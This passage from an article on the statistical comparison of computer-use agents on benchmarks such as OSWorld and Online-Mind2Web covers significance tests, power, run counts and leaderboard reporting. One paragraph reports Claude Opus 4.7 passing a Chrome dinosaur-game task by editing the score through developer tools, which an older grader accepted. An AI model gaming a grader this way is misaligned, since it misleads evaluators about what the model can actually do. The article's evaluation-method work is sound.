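The two runs on the same page differ much more in cost, at $171 for GPT-5 and $1,577 for Claude. Some recorded costs are double the true amount, but even if only Claude's figure is doubled, its run cost more than four times as much as GPT-5's. These figures exclude discounts for reusing earlier input, which could change the ratio. Still, a buyer choosing between the two systems has better reason to consider price than the 2.3-point accuracy gap.

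### The top of OSWorld-Verified

Yutori's copy of the OSWorld-Verified results lists the settings that matter for a comparison, including whether a score came from choosing among several attempts at a task. None of the top five scores did.

| Entry | Success rate | Runs | Step budget | Could run code | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | 1 | 100 | yes | 25 July |
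| Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 1 | 100 | no | 1 August |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.6% | 1 | 100 | yes | 21 May |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 1 | 100 | no | 1 August |
| Coasty CUA v1 | 82.8% | 1 | 100 | yes | 1 July |

The leader is 4.2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5, which is second, or about 15 of 361 tasks. Under the chi-square form of McNemar's test, this lead is significant if there are at most 57 discordant tasks, meaning tasks that only one of the two systems completed. The leader failed about 36 tasks and Claude Fable 5 about 51, so the lead is significant if they failed at least 15 of the same tasks. That seems likely, since Epoch AI's review found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which could cause both systems to fail them.

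The lead is therefore probably more than luck, but it reflects the whole system, not only the model. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, unlike Claude Fable 5, could run code. Changing the harness can also produce a gap of this size with the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official results, but Steel.dev lists it at 78.5% in a harness that Anthropic had revised, with a corrected zoom tool and a different limit on output per turn.

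Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 are easier to compare because they have the same developer, date and recorded settings. Their gap of 2.6 points is about nine tasks, which is significant only if there are 21 or fewer tasks that one model passed and the other failed. For that to be true, Opus 5 must have failed at least 45 of the 51 tasks that Fable 5 failed. This is possible if most of those tasks are broken or very hard, but it can't be confirmed from the total scores. In Anthropic's revised harness, Fable 5 averaged 85.0% over five runs, a point below its single run in the official results.

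Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) describes the company's Agent S as the first system to reach human level on the original OSWorld, with 72.6% against 72.36% for people. The human figure is 267 of 369 tasks, so the lead is less than one task. The column for multiple attempts in Yutori's copy of the table shows that Agent S chose among ten attempts at each task. With Claude Opus 4.5 and one attempt per task, Agent S3 averaged 66.0% over five runs, about six points below the human figure. The human score also predates the July 2025 repair of the tasks.

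### Full and partial completion on OSWorld 2.0

In June 2026, the best result on OSWorld 2.0 was from Claude Opus 4.8, which fully completed 20.6% of the 108 tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, according to the paper *OSWorld 2.0*. In August, Simular reported "a 73% success rate" for its agent, Sai, but its charts identify that figure as a partial score and give a full-completion rate of 28.25%. The increase was therefore 7.7 points in full completion and 18.2 points in partial score, not the 52 points between 20.6% and 73%.

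Snorkel AI, which helped build *OSWorld 2.0*, publishes both measures on its page for the benchmark. *StateAct*, which describes a harness that works mainly through code, also reports both.

| System | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in StateAct | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| Sai, August | 28.25% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower of two entries at maximum effort | 31.43% | 68.31% |
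| Sai on OSWorld 2.1, October | 41.7% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher of two entries at maximum effort | 44.33% | 77.67% |

Simular reported that Sai led Opus 5 by 2.4 points on the partial score, using Anthropic's figure of 70.57% for Opus 5. For full completion, it compared Sai with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 but left out Opus 5. The lower Opus 5 entry, which Steel.dev identifies as Snorkel's own run, is 3 points ahead of Sai on full completion and nearly 5 points behind on the partial score. Which system a customer would choose therefore depends on whether they need the whole job done or can finish it by hand.

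The two Opus 5 entries are 12.9 points apart on full completion, although both list the same effort and batched actions. The most likely explanation is a change in the benchmark. Simular quotes the higher entry's partial score as a result on OSWorld 2.1, and Steel.dev warns that successive releases changed tasks and grading. No whole number of successes out of 108 gives 44.33%, so the entry with that score may also leave out some tasks or average several runs.

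One task shows how a new grader can change a comparison. The agent has to reach a target score in Chrome's built-in dinosaur game. Sai wrote a program that watched the screen and jumped. Claude Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools, set the score to 150 and sent it to the server. The older grader passed this, but the current one gives zero to any attempt that uses those tools.

Simular ranks Sai above Opus on OSWorld 2.1 in the title of its post, but calls the two "on par" in the update below, with partial scores of 77.3% for Sai and 77.67% for Opus. Sai leads only when its score is given as 79.4% "counting repeated runs", which may give credit for extra attempts.

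Even Sai's lead over Opus 4.8, 28.25% to 20.6%, is uncertain. The gap is about eight tasks, which is statistically significant only if both systems ran on the same version of the benchmark and there were no more than 16 tasks that only one of them passed. For that to be true, Sai must have passed at least 18 of the roughly 22 tasks that Opus 4.8 passed.

### Tests for other kinds of results

McNemar's test requires one pass-or-fail result per task for each system. An evaluator who runs each task several times can still use the test by counting a task as passed only if every run succeeds. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues did this when they compared agents before and after a change to the instructions or desktop. This approach tests reliability rather than average success, so it doesn't detect an improvement from one success in three runs of a task to two.

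The Wilcoxon signed-rank test can detect such improvements. For each task, the evaluator subtracts one system's number of successes from the other's and drops the zeros. The evaluator then ranks the remaining differences by size, ignoring their signs and giving tied differences their average rank. Adding up the ranks of each system's wins shows which system has more or larger wins. Suppose *A* beats *B* by 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 successes on five tasks, and *B* beats *A* by 1 and 2 on two others. The four differences of 1 each have rank 2.5, the two differences of 2 each have rank 5.5, and the difference of 3 has rank 7. *A*'s ranks sum to 20 and *B*'s to 8. Two equal systems would average 14 each, and with only seven tasks, a split of 20 to 8 could easily arise by chance.

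McNemar's test and the Wilcoxon test can disagree, as they did when Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues clarified OSWorld's instructions. For Kimi K2.5, the number of tasks passed in all three runs rose by a net nine, which was not significant, but the rise in successes per task was significant. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the net gain of 22 tasks passed in all three runs was significant, but the change in successes per task was not. An evaluator who ran both tests and reported only the favourable one could claim success for either model, so evaluators have to choose the test before seeing the results. With one run per system, every nonzero difference on a task has the same size, so the large-sample Wilcoxon test gives the same answer as McNemar's.

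Evaluators need a different method for partial scores, the paired bootstrap. They draw 108 tasks at random from the 108 in OSWorld 2.0, allowing repeats and keeping both systems' scores on each task together. They calculate the gap between the systems in this sample, then repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the confidence interval. If tasks share templates, evaluators should draw whole templates instead of single tasks. This method would suit Sai's 2.4-point lead in partial score, but it requires both systems' scores on every task. From Sai's total score alone, evaluators can tell only that its standard error is at most 4.3 points.

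A bootstrap also has to resample independent units. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) evaluates a training method for computer-use agents. The researchers trained a model five times to click a particular filter on a copy of a job site. The five versions chose the correct click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of the test situations. The bootstrap pooled all 105 results and gave an interval of 44% to 63% around the average of 53%. That interval treats the results as independent, although each version contributed 21 of them. An ordinary interval based on the five training runs would extend from about 5% to the maximum of 100%.

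Running one finished model many times would not reveal this variation between training runs. Sahu and Pandey estimate that, if other training studies varied as much as theirs, a typical improvement measured from a single training run would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. This estimate applies to methods for training agents, whereas someone buying a finished agent needs to know only how that version performs.

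Mixed-effects models can handle many systems, unequal numbers of runs and grouped tasks in one analysis. A simple version for browser agents would be

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = average + system effect + task effect + template effect,

where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. The system effects are the quantities to compare. The model treats the task and template effects as random draws, which makes it suitable for claims about similar tasks. It also needs a term for systems that suit particular tasks if each system runs several times. Without that term, five runs of one task can count almost as five separate tasks.

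NIST's *New Report* (2026) summarises a test of mixed models on results from 22 language models and three question-answering benchmarks. The mixed models gave similar estimates of accuracy on a wider pool of questions to those from simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because mixed models assume more about how difficulty varies, and those assumptions can be wrong. Mixed models also estimate each question's difficulty, which can help auditors find faulty questions. For a simple comparison of two systems with complete results, McNemar's test or a bootstrap requires fewer assumptions.

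Elo ratings, which come from chess, are useful when not every system has attempted every task set. Zunic treats each task as a game. The system with the higher score from the LLM judge wins, and a difference of less than five points out of 100 is a draw, because the same judge's scores can move by about that much. If one system's rating is *d* points higher, its expected share of the points is

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

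Browser Use rated six configurations on 106 tasks. The top four fell within 56 rating points, and Zunic writes that he "wouldn't call it a ranking". That gap gives the first an expected score of 58% against the fourth. On 106 tasks, the standard error of that score is up to 4.9 percentage points, so the advantage over an even split is about 1.6 standard errors. The 1,590 games are a smaller sample than their number suggests, because they come from only 636 attempts at the same 106 tasks.

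The band for draws removes small differences in judging, but it also hides a small advantage that recurs on every task. Elo only combines the judge's verdicts, so it doesn't correct a faulty judge.

### How many tasks and runs a small lead needs

A lead can be real and still fail a test because the benchmark is too small. The chance that a test detects a true lead is its power, and evaluators usually aim for 80%. If the systems disagree on a share *d* of tasks and the true lead is δ, the number of tasks needed for 80% power at the 5% threshold is approximately

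*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − δ²))²/δ².

The first term sets how large the observed lead must be to count as significant, and the second leaves room for bad luck. With 17% discordant tasks, the formula gives these sizes:

| True lead, in points | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 130 |
| 5 | about 530 |
| 2 | about 3,300 |
| 1 | about 13,300 |

With this power, evaluators could detect a lead of about 4 points on WebArena, the largest of the six main benchmarks with 812 tasks. They could detect a lead of 6.7 points on Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) and 11 points on OSWorld 2.0 (108 tasks). These figures may be optimistic because the 17% disagreement rate comes from one system run twice. Two different systems will often disagree on more tasks, and if they disagree twice as often, detecting the same lead takes about twice as many tasks.

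An underpowered test also exaggerates the leads it finds. If the true lead on Online-Mind2Web is 2 points, a comparison of single runs would be significant only about 13% of the time. The observed lead would have to reach 4.7 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction would be more than twice the true lead.

Repeated runs help most with a claim about the listed tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each system needs from the standard deviation σ of its total score between runs. The calculation for 80% power simplifies to

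runs per system = 15.7 × σ²/δ².

When the standard deviation is 1.5 points, the median in the coding experiments, testing a 2-point lead takes nine runs of each system and testing a 1-point lead takes 36. More consistent systems need far fewer runs, so if the standard deviation is 0.7 points, two runs of each are enough to test a 2-point lead.

Adjusted for the smaller number of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, the median standard deviation is 1.9 points. Detecting a true lead of 2.33 points, the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, would take 11 runs of each system. Those runs would cost about $19,000 at the recorded prices, or half that if the recorded costs of both systems are double the true amounts. On OSWorld 2.0, detecting a 2-point lead would take about 41 runs of each system. For GPT-5.5 with batched actions and Claude Opus 4.7 without them, those runs would cost about $271,000 at the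 prices on Snorkel's page.

If a claimed lead is meant to hold on similar tasks outside the benchmark, repeated runs cannot replace new tasks. Suppose half of the 17% disagreement is luck and the rest reflects lasting differences in which tasks suit each system. Detecting a 2-point lead would then take about 3,300 tasks with one run each, 2,000 with five runs, and 1,700 even with unlimited runs. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, no number of runs would give 80% power to detect a lead below 4.7 points.

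### Many systems and one winner

The 5% threshold applies to one comparison chosen in advance. The 22 entries on the *Online Mind2Web* page form 231 pairs, and about 12 of those pairs would appear significantly different even if all the systems were equally good. The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, but it is strict when many comparisons overlap. Stricter thresholds also require more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point lead takes nine runs per system at the 5% level and 20 at the 0.1% level.

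Dunnett's test loses less power if evaluators only need to compare each system with one reference system. It accounts for the use of the same reference score in every comparison. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used this test with a mixed-effects model to compare language models on yes-or-no questions about 200 papers. It found no evidence that four of them differed from the reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. This does not prove that the models are equal. To support that claim, an evaluator has to choose a margin, such as 2 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

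The Benjamini–Hochberg method is useful for searching through many results because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among those called significant. The evaluator sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its position times 0.05/*m*. That result and all those before it count as discoveries. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied this correction to its main tests and labelled the others exploratory, so readers can see which results need confirmation.

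These corrections do not remove the bias from selecting the best of several scores. That bias inflates the top score on a leaderboard, just as it inflates a score reported from the best of several harnesses. Dunnett's test has the same weakness if the evaluator chooses the reference system only because it ranked first.

Developers can introduce this bias before a result reaches the leaderboard. In Steel.dev's OSWorld 2.0 table, Gemini 4 Argon's 69.2% is the best of three runs, while Claude Opus 5's 70.6% is a five-run average. If a system's scores had a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the best of three would exceed the system's mean score by 1.7 points on average. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is its highest score across effort settings, which gives it a similar advantage.

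An interval for a system's rank is more informative than its place in the table. One simple way to compute the interval is to count how many competitors are significantly better and how many are significantly worse. Among *k* systems, the best possible rank is one plus the number that are better, and the worst is *k* minus the number that are worse.

No entry scores higher than GPT-5 in SeeAct. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, its lead over another entry must be 5.7 points to be statistically significant, and it leads 14 of the other 21 entries by that much. Its rank could therefore be anywhere from first to eighth. After a Bonferroni correction for 21 comparisons, the required lead rises to 8.8 points and the range of possible ranks widens to first to ninth. These figures are approximate because the calculation does not use the actual discordant tasks, those that one system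 completed and the other failed.

An evaluator with the full results can instead estimate many plausible sets of abilities, rank the systems in each set and report the middle 95% of each system's ranks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* uses this approach to estimate uncertainty in model ranks. Its method can also include uncertainty about the harness, which a McNemar test of two fixed systems omits.

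### An order of work

A careful test of a lead could follow these steps:

1. State which systems the claim covers and whether it concerns the listed tasks, similar tasks or the models themselves. Choose the smallest lead that would matter to a user. A claim about models requires several harnesses.
2. Fix the task version, full or partial scoring, step budget, number of attempts, grader and statistical test before seeing the results.
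3. Estimate the share of discordant tasks from earlier results or a small trial, then calculate how many tasks and runs the claim needs. If the benchmark is too small, make a narrower claim or find more tasks.
4. Run the systems over the same period and alternate between them. If a website fails for a day, it should affect both equally. Use the same number of runs for each.
5. Read the discordant attempts without knowing which system produced them. Apply one rule for excluding broken tasks to both systems, including tasks that they pass, since removing only the leader's failures would create an advantage.
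6. Calculate the gap and its confidence interval from the paired results. Keep variants of a template together and correct for the number of comparisons.
7. If the leading configuration was the best of several, test it again and use only the new runs.
8. Publish the score of every run, the result of every task, the exact model and harness, all the settings, the grader's version, any excluded tasks and the cost. If the interval includes zero, report that the order is unresolved.

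The early steps matter most, because statistics cannot fix a comparison between full and partial scores. Step 5 also deserves time. When two systems differ by seven tasks, a person can read every attempt at the tasks that only one system passed in an afternoon or two, and may find that the ranking depended on a blocked website or a strict grader.

### What the published rules require

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard already publishes much of this. Its *Online Mind2Web* page lists each entry's harness, model, cost and number of runs, and marks results that the leaderboard's team reproduced. Every entry has this mark but only one run. The page can combine repeated submissions under one agent name, and its "confidence intervals" then run from the lowest score to the highest. With two runs, this range is closer to a 50% interval than a 95% interval, because the runs fall on opposite sides of the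 system's typical score only half the time. The range also widens as runs are added, while a confidence interval for the average should narrow.

XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, is stricter about who runs the test. To enter the verified leaderboard, a team normally has to let the maintainers run its agent and publish its code, and supply a report explaining how the agent works. Trusted institutions may send monitoring data and trajectories instead. The underlying model can remain private. XLANG Lab also publishes the verified trajectories, which should let outsiders find the tasks that one system passes and another fails. These rules guard against undisclosed tricks and unequal settings but do not require repeated runs.

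NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) introduced a voluntary draft guide for people who test language models and agents. The guide's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered findings on the reliability of agents. In a separate NIST report on statistical models, Keller and colleagues ask evaluators to disclose their assumptions and the kind of accuracy they are reporting. Anyone applying the report's methods to browser agents still has to deal with changing websites and differences between harnesses.

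The usual objection to more testing is its cost. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that repeated runs are a burden, particularly for universities, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. That argument is persuasive for a company about to move thousands of users to a new agent, but less so for a small research group that would have to pay $271,000 to resolve a difference of two tasks.

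Much of the procedure takes little work, however. Once the runs exist, evaluators can publish the result of each task, which lets anyone calculate a paired interval, and they can label partial scores clearly. They can reserve repeated runs for the few systems that a decision depends on. Rerunning only the tasks where the systems' results differed would take even fewer runs, but it would miss tasks where one lucky pass or unlucky failure had hidden a real difference.

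Evaluators also don't need to resolve every small gap. A group that can afford only one run of each system can publish the interval and call the result a tie. A buyer can then choose based on price, speed or reliability, and pay for more runs only if a 2-point difference would change the choice.
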